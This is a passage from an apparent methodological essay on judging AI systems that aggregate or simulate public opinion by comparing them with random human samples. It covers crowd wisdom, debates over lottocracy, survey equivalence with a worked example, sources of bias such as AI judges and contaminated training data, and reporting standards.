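The crowd was only moderately better than a typical member on any one question, but it was more consistent. People who guessed one product's price well often guessed the next one badly, so the crowd's rank rose by 32 percentage points when Simoiu and colleagues scored all 20 price questions together. The crowd's rank rose by only 13 points on population questions, where some people were reliably good at estimating.

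An AI aggregator that combines many people's guesses should beat a single random person, because combining guesses reduces random error. Beating one person is a weak test, though, since a fairly small random sample gains most of the same advantage. As with a biased survey, adding more answers doesn't reduce the bias, which here is the gap between the whole population's average guess and the truth.

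Suppose that people's guesses of the reservoir's cost are £50 million too low on average, with a standard deviation of £200 million. One random person's guess has a typical error of £206 million. The average of 50 guesses has a typical error of £57 million, and the average of a million guesses has one of £50 million. The first 50 people remove nearly all the error that averaging can remove, so the fair baseline is the average of a random sample. (Simoiu and colleagues used medians, for which the arithmetic is similar but not identical.)

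Averaging cannot remove a mistake that most people share. If only 40 per cent of the public would answer a yes/no question correctly, a random panel that votes by majority will usually get it wrong, and a larger panel will be wrong more often. Evaluators should therefore score both the aggregator and the sample against the facts. An aggregator that identifies the people who know most about a subject might beat the sample by a wide margin, and a single expert might beat both.

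A crowd's accuracy can also depend on whether people see others' answers before giving their own. When Simoiu and colleagues showed some participants the crowd's current answer first, the share of multiple-choice questions that the crowd got right fell from 72 to 67 per cent. Crowds whose first three answers were poor tended not to recover. The effect on numerical questions was less clear, since the crowd's average rank fell slightly but so did its average relative error, from 22 to 19 per cent. Showing people the three most recent answers made no clear difference.

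Members of the baseline sample should therefore answer before they see any running total. They can still discuss the question, since discussion lets people exchange reasons as well as answers. But a panel that has talked for a weekend may share mistakes that its members would not have made separately, so evaluators of factual estimates should collect answers both before and after any discussion.

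A random sample therefore still works as a baseline when a question has a right answer. The difference is in which figure to take from the sample, and in measuring success by accuracy instead of resemblance to the public.

### Whether a random panel may speak for everyone

Some philosophers want citizens chosen by lottery to replace elected legislators. *A Lottocratic Political System Would Empower Ordinary People* (Guerrero, 2025) defends this system, called "lottocracy". In a Rutgers University interview, *Replacing elections with random selection could free the legislature*, Guerrero proposed 30 legislatures of 300 people, each covering one subject, such as transport or education. Members would serve three years and study their subject in detail. Guerrero's later book has 20 such legislatures, according to a review, *Lottocracy* (Greene, 2026).

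Guerrero argues that elections lead to rule by the rich. Candidates need money and fame, and millionaires and lawyers make up a far larger share of the US Congress than of the population. A lottery would produce legislators who resemble the public and owe nothing to donors.

Lafont (2017), in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*, denies that resembling the public gives a panel the authority to decide. Supporters value such panels both as a mirror of the public and as a filter that turns hasty opinions into considered ones. Lafont objects that the second role undermines the first. The discussions are meant to change the panel's views, which match the public's beforehand but often don't afterwards. The panel can then no longer claim to speak for the public.

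A second part of the argument applies even if no panelist changes their mind. A representative panel on abortion will include people who agree with Planned Parenthood and others who agree with the Pro-Life Action League. Its majority will resemble the majority of the public, but citizens in the minority have no reason to think its conclusion is the one they would have reached.

Defenders of deliberative polls can reply that a government that follows public opinion has to follow some majority, and should prefer one that has considered the evidence. Nobody would want a court to use the verdict a jury would have given before the trial. This is a good argument for listening to the panel but a weaker one for obeying it, because a jury gets its authority from the law that established it, not from its members' resemblance to the public.

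*The Oasis and the Mirage. Lottocracy as a Test for Democratic Theory* reviews a 2024 book by Lafont and Nadia Urbinati. The reviewer, Pénigaud de Mourgues, doubts their claim that the mirror and the filter really conflict, since elected parliaments also claim to reflect the range of opinion and to pick out the best arguments, and few people find this contradictory. Pénigaud de Mourgues is more sympathetic to their argument that an equal chance of holding power is different from sharing it equally. If 300 people make the laws for 50 million adults, each adult has the same six-in-a-million chance of being a lawmaker, whereas in an election everyone helps to choose between competing programmes at the same time. Pénigaud de Mourgues, who observed two French citizens' assemblies, also criticises both sides for paying too little attention to how real assemblies work.

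Landa and Pevnick (2020), in *Is Random Selection a Cure for the Ills of Electoral Representation?*, focus on incentives. Politicians who sell favours risk losing the next election, but legislators chosen by lottery will leave office whatever they do. A trade association could become known for giving well-paid jobs to former members who had voted its way. Shorter terms would leave less time for such deals, but would also make members more dependent on the officials who brief them. Giving members less power would make them less worth corrupting, but also less able to change anything. Boston Review's *Lottocracy* adds that powerful interests that can shape voters' opinions through the media can do the same to people chosen by lottery.

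Landa and Pevnick have no evidence from real lottocracies, because none exist. They argue that the good behaviour of advisory panels is weak evidence of how panels with power would behave, since lobbyists currently gain little by influencing advisory panels. They therefore want citizens to treat a panel's conclusions as important evidence but not as a decision. The same caution applies to testing AI aggregators. If a random panel's verdict determined which company won a large government contract for one, the companies would have a strong reason to influence the panel's members.

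In *Sortition as Anti-Corruption*, Bagg thinks lotteries suit oversight better than lawmaking. Laws compete for money and affect one another, so legislators chosen by lot would need years of training, which would give the trainers many opportunities to steer them. Bagg proposes citizen oversight juries that sit for a few days or weeks and answer a narrow question, such as whether officials who approved a merger had favoured a company at the public's expense. Each side would present its case, as in a trial. The company could not influence who was on the jury, and the jurors would have no careers in the industry to protect.

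Resemblance to the public matters less when a jury is checking an AI aggregator, if the question is narrow enough. A small jury cannot reflect every opinion in a country, but it can recognise a corrupt decision, and checking an aggregator is a similar task. A random jury could read a sample of comments and the AI summary of them, hear from the system's developer and a critic, and decide whether the summary had left out something important.

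Some political scientists object to the idea of combining AI with sortition to improve democracy. They argue that it treats the public as individuals whose opinions an organiser can sample, discuss and combine. In practice, people form many of their political opinions in parties, unions, churches and campaigns, which compete and bargain for years. The losers accept defeat partly because they expect to win something later, and neither a temporary panel nor an AI summary of opinions gives them that expectation.

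Doctors, patients and donors' families argued for a decade about the rules for allocating donor kidneys in the United States before they reached a compromise that most could accept. A random sample could have revealed the public's preferences within weeks, but it could not have made these groups accept the result. This is a serious objection to replacing politics with either a random sample or an algorithm, but it gives no reason to trust the algorithm more than the sample.

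A random sample's accuracy as a measure of opinion doesn't depend on who has the authority to decide, so questions of authority are no reason to reject it as a baseline. But even a perfect match with the sample would show only that an aggregator reports opinion accurately, and somebody with the authority to decide would still have to do so. Lever (2023) argues similarly in *Random Selection, Democracy and Citizen Expertise* that even if lotteries produced wiser legislators than elections do, there might be moral and political reasons to prefer elections.

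### Prejudice and small groups

An accurate sample reproduces the public's prejudices along with its other opinions. It may also contain nobody from the group a decision would harm most. If 300 people live in the valley a reservoir would flood, a random sample of 1,000 adults from the whole country will almost certainly include none of them. Even if the sample correctly shows that 70 per cent of the public support the reservoir, and an aggregator matches that figure exactly, flooding the valley may still be unfair.

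Lotteries can nevertheless help minorities. Amar (1984) argued that ordinary elections disadvantage minority groups in ways that lottery voting would not. Under lottery voting, everyone in a district votes, and one ballot drawn at random decides who represents it. A party with 10 per cent support in every district would usually win no seats in an ordinary election but could expect about a tenth of them under lottery voting. Amar noted that the system would help scattered ideological minorities, such as libertarians and socialists, as well as ethnic ones.

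Lafont opposes giving random panels power, but suggests that minorities could use the panels' conclusions to challenge an established majority. If a representative panel comes to agree with the minority after hearing the evidence, this suggests that the majority might change its view if it heard the evidence too.

Proportional influence does not necessarily protect a minority, because a group with a tenth of the seats can still lose every vote. A lottery that gives every minority a chance to win also gives one to minorities who want to harm others. Suppose 5 per cent of people would forbid a religious group to build places of worship and everyone else would allow it. A majority vote would never impose the ban, but random dictatorship, in which one randomly chosen person decides, would do so one time in 20.

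The best reply is to separate measuring opinions from deciding what to do about them. An estimate of public opinion should include prejudiced answers, because a government that wants to reduce prejudice needs to know how common it is. Courts, legislators and laws that protect rights can then restrict what the government does with the result. If the aim is to learn what the people in the valley think, the sample should be drawn from the valley. An official could report its results beside the national figures without treating 300 people as a national majority.

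This reply works for estimates and summaries, which somebody reads before anyone acts on them. It works less well for preference training, because a trained model affects its users directly. Matching a random panel perfectly would be a fault in such a model, because giving every answer in proportion to its public support would mean expressing the hostile view about places of worship in roughly 50,000 of every million conversations on the subject.

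On such questions, the objection does show that the baseline is the wrong standard for how a model should behave. Developers need separate rules, such as a ban on encouraging discrimination or a minimum level of benefit for each person, which Wojtowicz and colleagues considered. They should test the model against those rules directly and not count a departure from the panel's answers as a failure when the rules require it. For the many questions where no such rule applies, such as how long or formal an answer should be, a random panel's preferences are still a reasonable standard.

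## How should the comparison be designed and reported?

Even where a random sample is the right standard, the result depends heavily on the evaluator's choices. Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Survey Equivalence*, showed that one simulated program for predicting people's judgements could be equivalent to two, four or six human raters, depending on how they combined the raters' answers and scored the predictions. An evaluator who makes such choices after seeing the results can pick the ones that make the system look best.

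### A procedure

1. Write down which population the system should represent and what it should match, such as opinion now, opinion after discussion, or a fact.
2. Choose the test questions and one main error measure, and publish the plan before running the system.
3. Build a baseline that produces the same kind of output at the same length.
4. Work out how many interviews the system's budget would buy, and test a sample of that size too.
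5. Recruit separate people to supply the reference answers or judge the results.
6. Draw many random samples, score each one, and report the share that beat the system.
7. Repeat the analysis for each important group, and report the worst questions as well as the average.

Publishing the plan matters more here than in most surveys because rerunning a model costs almost nothing. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns that this tempts researchers to try many analyses and keep the best. It suggests registering the plan in stages so that researchers can develop their prompts first. Even minor choices affect the result. When Bang and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.2 one question at a time instead of twenty, its worth rose from 23.2 people to 26.5, while GPT-6 Astra's fell slightly.

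The third step means comparing five selected comments with five random ones, and a summary with random quotations of the same length. A model trained on everyone's feedback should be compared with one that has had the same amount of training on a random panel's feedback. The system and the baseline should also start with the same information. If the system has last month's poll, the analyst who interviews 50 people should have it too.

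Comparing a system with a random sample that costs the same can change the conclusion. If the system costs £2,000 to run and check, and an interview costs £20, the same money would buy 100 interviews. A system that is only as accurate as a random sample of 60 people would therefore be less accurate than the interviews, although it might still be faster.

The baseline sample must not include anyone who supplied the reference answers. If an evaluator draws 50 people from a reference group of 200 and compares their average with the group's, the sample will look as accurate as 67 people, because its members supplied a quarter of the reference answers. Compared with a separate group of 200, the same 50 people would look only as accurate as 40, because that group's average is also noisy. Evaluators can correct for this noise, as in the worked example below.

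One random sample may be lucky or unlucky, so the sixth step is to draw many. Bang and colleagues tested a rule for choosing which ten survey questions to put to real people when a model has to predict the rest. With five of the six models they tried, the rule did better than all five random choices of ten questions. That is encouraging, but a rule no better than chance would beat all five draws one time in six, and models tend to make the same errors, so the six results are not independent. When people's answers are already on file, scoring a thousand random draws takes very little computation.

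*Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?* (Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour, 2025) proposes three checks that can reveal faults in simulated publics before researchers recruit any participants. If a model predicts that men will rate a claim's harmfulness at 3 and women at 4, its prediction for the average person should lie between 3 and 4. Its answers should also stay about the same after a minor update, and groups should differ where they are already known to differ. No model tested in the paper passed all three checks, though the models date from 2023 and 2024.

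### Survey equivalence

Resnick and colleagues designed their method for tasks on which people disagree, such as deciding whether a comment is a personal attack. A classifier's survey equivalence is the smallest number of human raters who would predict another person's rating as well as the classifier does. The calculation requires several ratings of every item:

1. Set one rater aside.
2. Draw k of the other raters at random, and combine their ratings into a prediction of what the missing rater said.
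3. Score the prediction, and average the scores over many draws and over different missing raters.
4. Repeat for every possible k, starting from zero, and plot accuracy against the number of raters.
5. Score the classifier against the same missing raters, and find the point where the curve reaches its score.

The answer can be a fraction. A value of 4.31 means that the classifier does as well as a survey that asks five people about 31 per cent of the items and four people about the rest.

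The curve normally rises quickly and then flattens, because each extra rater adds less than the one before. Where it is flat, a tiny difference in accuracy corresponds to a difference of several raters, so the equivalent number of raters should be reported with an interval. Resnick and colleagues obtain one by resampling the items 500 times. For the simulated program equivalent to 4.31 raters, the interval ran from 2.9 to 4.8.

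If the evaluator averages the raters' answers and scores the average by squared error, survey equivalence equals the equivalent sample size. Let V be the variance of one person's answer and G the system's mean squared error. When the target is one missing person's answer, the expected squared error is V + V/k for k raters and V + G for the system. These are equal when k = V/G.

Other scores can give very different results. The simulated program predicted whether people would prefer a picture of a cat or one of a dog. When Resnick and colleagues counted how often its choice agreed with a rater's, and let the human sample decide by majority vote, the program did as well as a sample of 4.3 people. When they scored probabilities instead, the figure was 6.3 people if the human prediction was the share of votes, but only 2.0 if it came from a method that learns from other items how far to trust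 a few votes. The share of votes scores worse because it gives the cat a probability of 100 per cent after a single vote, and the score penalizes that overconfidence severely.

Combining the human sample carelessly makes a system look better than it is. Gao and colleagues similarly advise, for their own measure, comparing a language model with an algorithm well suited to the problem.

One of the real cases in *Survey Equivalence* uses an aggregator, the website Reddit, where hundreds or thousands of people may see an image and vote it up or down. Knowing which of two images had the higher score predicted another person's preference about as well as asking 2.4 people. The size of the gap between the scores might have added some information. A classifier of news credibility was equivalent to 0.48 raters. A classifier that detected personal attacks on Wikipedia was equivalent to 7.6 raters,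 though with wide error bars. Its developers had estimated between three and five, using a different score, reference group and mix of comments.

*Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) applies the method to AI judges that rate how well an advertisement would fit into a chatbot's answer. Its results suggest that beating most individuals is a low bar. GPT-5's ratings tracked the average of the other participants better than 29 of 36 individuals' ratings did, but only about as well as a random sample of two raters would.

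### A worked example

Suppose a system estimates the share of the public who would say yes to each of 50 questions. The average variance of one person's answer is 0.21. Measured against a reference survey of 1,000 people, the system's root-mean-square error is 6 percentage points. Its mean squared error is therefore 0.0036, and its equivalent sample size is 0.21/0.0036, or about 58.

Part of that error belongs to the reference survey. A random sample of 1,000 has an expected squared error of 0.21/1,000, or 0.00021, which the evaluator can subtract. With M people in the reference survey:

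corrected equivalent sample size = V/(observed mean squared error − V/M)

The denominator is now 0.00339, so the system is equivalent to a random sample of 62 people. Without the correction, even a perfect system would appear equivalent to a sample of only about 1,000, because differences between its results and the reference survey's would count as its error.

The average may hide a group that the system represents badly. If the system's typical error for one group is 15 points and the variance is again 0.21, it is about as accurate as a random sample of nine members of that group. The correction can matter much more for a single group, because the reference survey may include only a few of its members.

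| | Typical error | People in the reference survey | Worth before correction | Worth after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole public | 6 points | 1,000 | 58 | 62 |
| Group | 15 points | 100 | 9 | 10 |
| Smaller group | 15 points | 20 | 9 | 18 |

In the last row, nearly half of the squared error comes from the reference survey, so the result is weak evidence about the system. Weighting makes the reference survey even noisier. Bang and colleagues calculated that if weighting had doubled the variance of the published group figures, Claude Fable 5.2 with the national result would have been as accurate as a random sample of 196 group members instead of 163.

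Fifty questions is also a small sample. If the system's errors are independent and roughly normal, the 95 per cent interval around the figure of 62 people runs from about 39 to 91. It would be wider if most of the error came from a few questions, as it did in Bang and colleagues' tests.

The spread of the random samples helps readers interpret the figure. Under the same assumptions, about one in six random panels of 50 would be more accurate than this system over the 50 questions, as would about half of panels of 62 and more than 99 per cent of panels of 100. An official who reads only that the system "beats 50 people" would not learn that a fair number of panels of that size would be more accurate.

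### How many people should answer each question

An evaluator with a fixed budget has to choose between more items and more people rating each item. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, studied this choice by simulation, using patterns of disagreement from five real datasets on subjects such as toxic comments. They simulated one model that answered exactly as people do and another whose answers were slightly distorted, then checked whether a statistical test could tell which was better. On every dataset, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough with at least one of their measures. The successful design with the fewest total ratings almost always had more than ten ratings per item, whereas researchers commonly collect between one and five.

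The best way to split a fixed budget between items and raters depends on the measure. Korn and Welty (2026), summarizing this work in *Building better AI benchmarks*, recommend more items to match the majority's answer and more raters to match the full range of answers. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, found that five to ten ratings per item were too few for many common measures, and that collecting as many as 100 could be a better use of a fixed budget.

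For estimates of a share, the equivalent sample size itself gives a useful rule. If errors are roughly normal, the variance of the estimated G is proportional to:

K × (G + V/K)²

Here K is the number of people who answer each question, and the total number of answers is fixed. The expression is smallest when K equals V/G, so the ideal number of people per question is the size of the random sample that would be as accurate as the system. With 50,000 answers, putting 50 questions to 1,000 people each measures the example system's squared error to within about 21 per cent, while putting about 800 questions to 62 people each measures it to within 10 per cent.

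Few evaluators have 800 suitable questions, and small samples make the correction larger, so the correction has to be right. But an evaluator who already has several hundred people per question and can collect more answers should usually add questions rather than people, unless the result for one particular question or small group matters in itself.

### What can distort the result

A biased reference survey can make a system look either better or worse than it is, and the correction above removes only the survey's random error. Suppose the survey is also wrong by 4 points on a typical question. If its mistakes are unrelated to the system's, the system in the example is worth about 117 people instead of 62. If the system makes the same mistakes, perhaps because it learned from the same company's polls, it is worth only about 42. Evaluators therefore need to know how accurate the survey has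 been on questions with known answers, and how it keeps out fake participants. *Pew Research warns AI-generated polling and fake respondents threaten survey accuracy* (2026) reports that Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, takes the threat of fake participants seriously.

When the output is text, the judge can introduce bias. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) found that language models preferred AI-written summaries to human ones, even when a different or smaller model had written them. The preference was stronger when the two summaries shared less wording. Switching to a different company's model may not help, since *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found no detectable extra preference for a model's own writing. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) cites evidence from medicine that part of the bias comes from length and writing style.

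People can disagree sharply with such a judge. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), human evaluators preferred human summaries to those of all five models tested, with win rates between 70 and 95 per cent. AI judges set up to reduce bias reached similar conclusions about how informative and faithful the summaries were, so the bias is not inevitable. But evaluators need human ratings of the same texts to know whether a particular AI judge is free of it. People should make the final judgement in a comparison with participants' own words.

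Questions from the training data cause a different error, because the system can recall an answer instead of estimating it. The safest test uses questions whose results came out after the developer had finished training the model, with web search switched off. Bang and colleagues also developed their method on polls up to early November 2026, fixed it, and then ran it once on 126 questions from the next two weekly polls. The models performed as well as random samples of between 12 and 33 people, and the main findings held. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) similarly suggests that researchers commit to an analysis before the model they will use has been released.

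Systems that predict individuals, such as digital twins, raise another problem, which is that people don't always repeat their own answers. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) uses data from 2,058 Americans who did the same 17 experimental tasks twice, which shows how consistent they were. Researchers often treat this consistency as a ceiling and divide the model's accuracy by it. On the overall score in *Plausible but Not Valid*, for instance, the best language model looks better when compared with people's own consistency than with a perfect score of 1.

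Retest agreement is only a rough ceiling, though. Suppose everyone gives their usual answer to a yes/no question 80 per cent of the time. Two answers from the same person will then agree 68 per cent of the time, but a system that always predicted each person's usual answer would be right 80 per cent of the time. A twin with 60 per cent accuracy therefore reaches 88 per cent of the retest figure but only 75 per cent of the highest possible accuracy. Evaluators should report the raw accuracy beside the adjusted one. Estimates of a share need no such adjustment, because the same inconsistency affects the random sample.

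### What to report

Published comparisons between AI and people often leave out basic facts about the people. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined 101 reports on tests of models that interpret images. Only 49 included a human baseline, and just one of those gave the participants' time limit. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 115 human baselines and concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to measure performance differences reliably. They offer a checklist for designing and reporting better baselines.

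*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, has requirements that would also suit aggregators. For a human baseline, developers must report how many people took part, how they were recruited, their qualifications and the resources they could use. They must also report any differences between the human test and the AI test. A developer with no human baseline must explain why one would be inappropriate or impractical.

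A report on an aggregator should include the exact model version, the prompts, the number of random draws, and the cost of both the aggregator and the random sample. It should also give the error on every question, so that other researchers can recalculate the equivalent sample size with a different correction or for only the kind of question they care about.

### What each result justifies

The table gives a rough guide for estimates of a share, again with an average variance of 0.21. It applies only to populations and questions like those in the test.

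| Result | Typical error | What it justifies | What it does not justify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loses to ten people | More than 14 points | Asking ten people instead | Publishing the system's estimates |
| Matches a hundred people | About 4.6 points | Identifying majorities of about 60 per cent or more, or supplementing a small survey | Calling a close question, or describing groups without a separate test |
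| Beats a thousand people | Less than 1.5 points | Replacing a routine poll on familiar questions, with occasional checks against real answers | Dropping human surveys on new subjects |

The last result would be the hardest to establish because the reference has to be accurate to well within 1.5 points. Few surveys are that accurate, so the evaluator would probably need official counts or election results. A figure that high is also a reason to check again whether the answers were in the training data.

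The American Association for Public Opinion Research's *Code of Ethics* (2026) reserves "poll" and "survey" for data that come mainly from human respondents, so the output of a system that passed the comparison still could not be called a poll under that code. The code also requires researchers to identify any AI-generated cases in a study of public opinion. The Insights Association, the trade body for market research, similarly advises in its *Code in Action* against presenting synthetic data as equivalent to people's answers without appropriate validation.
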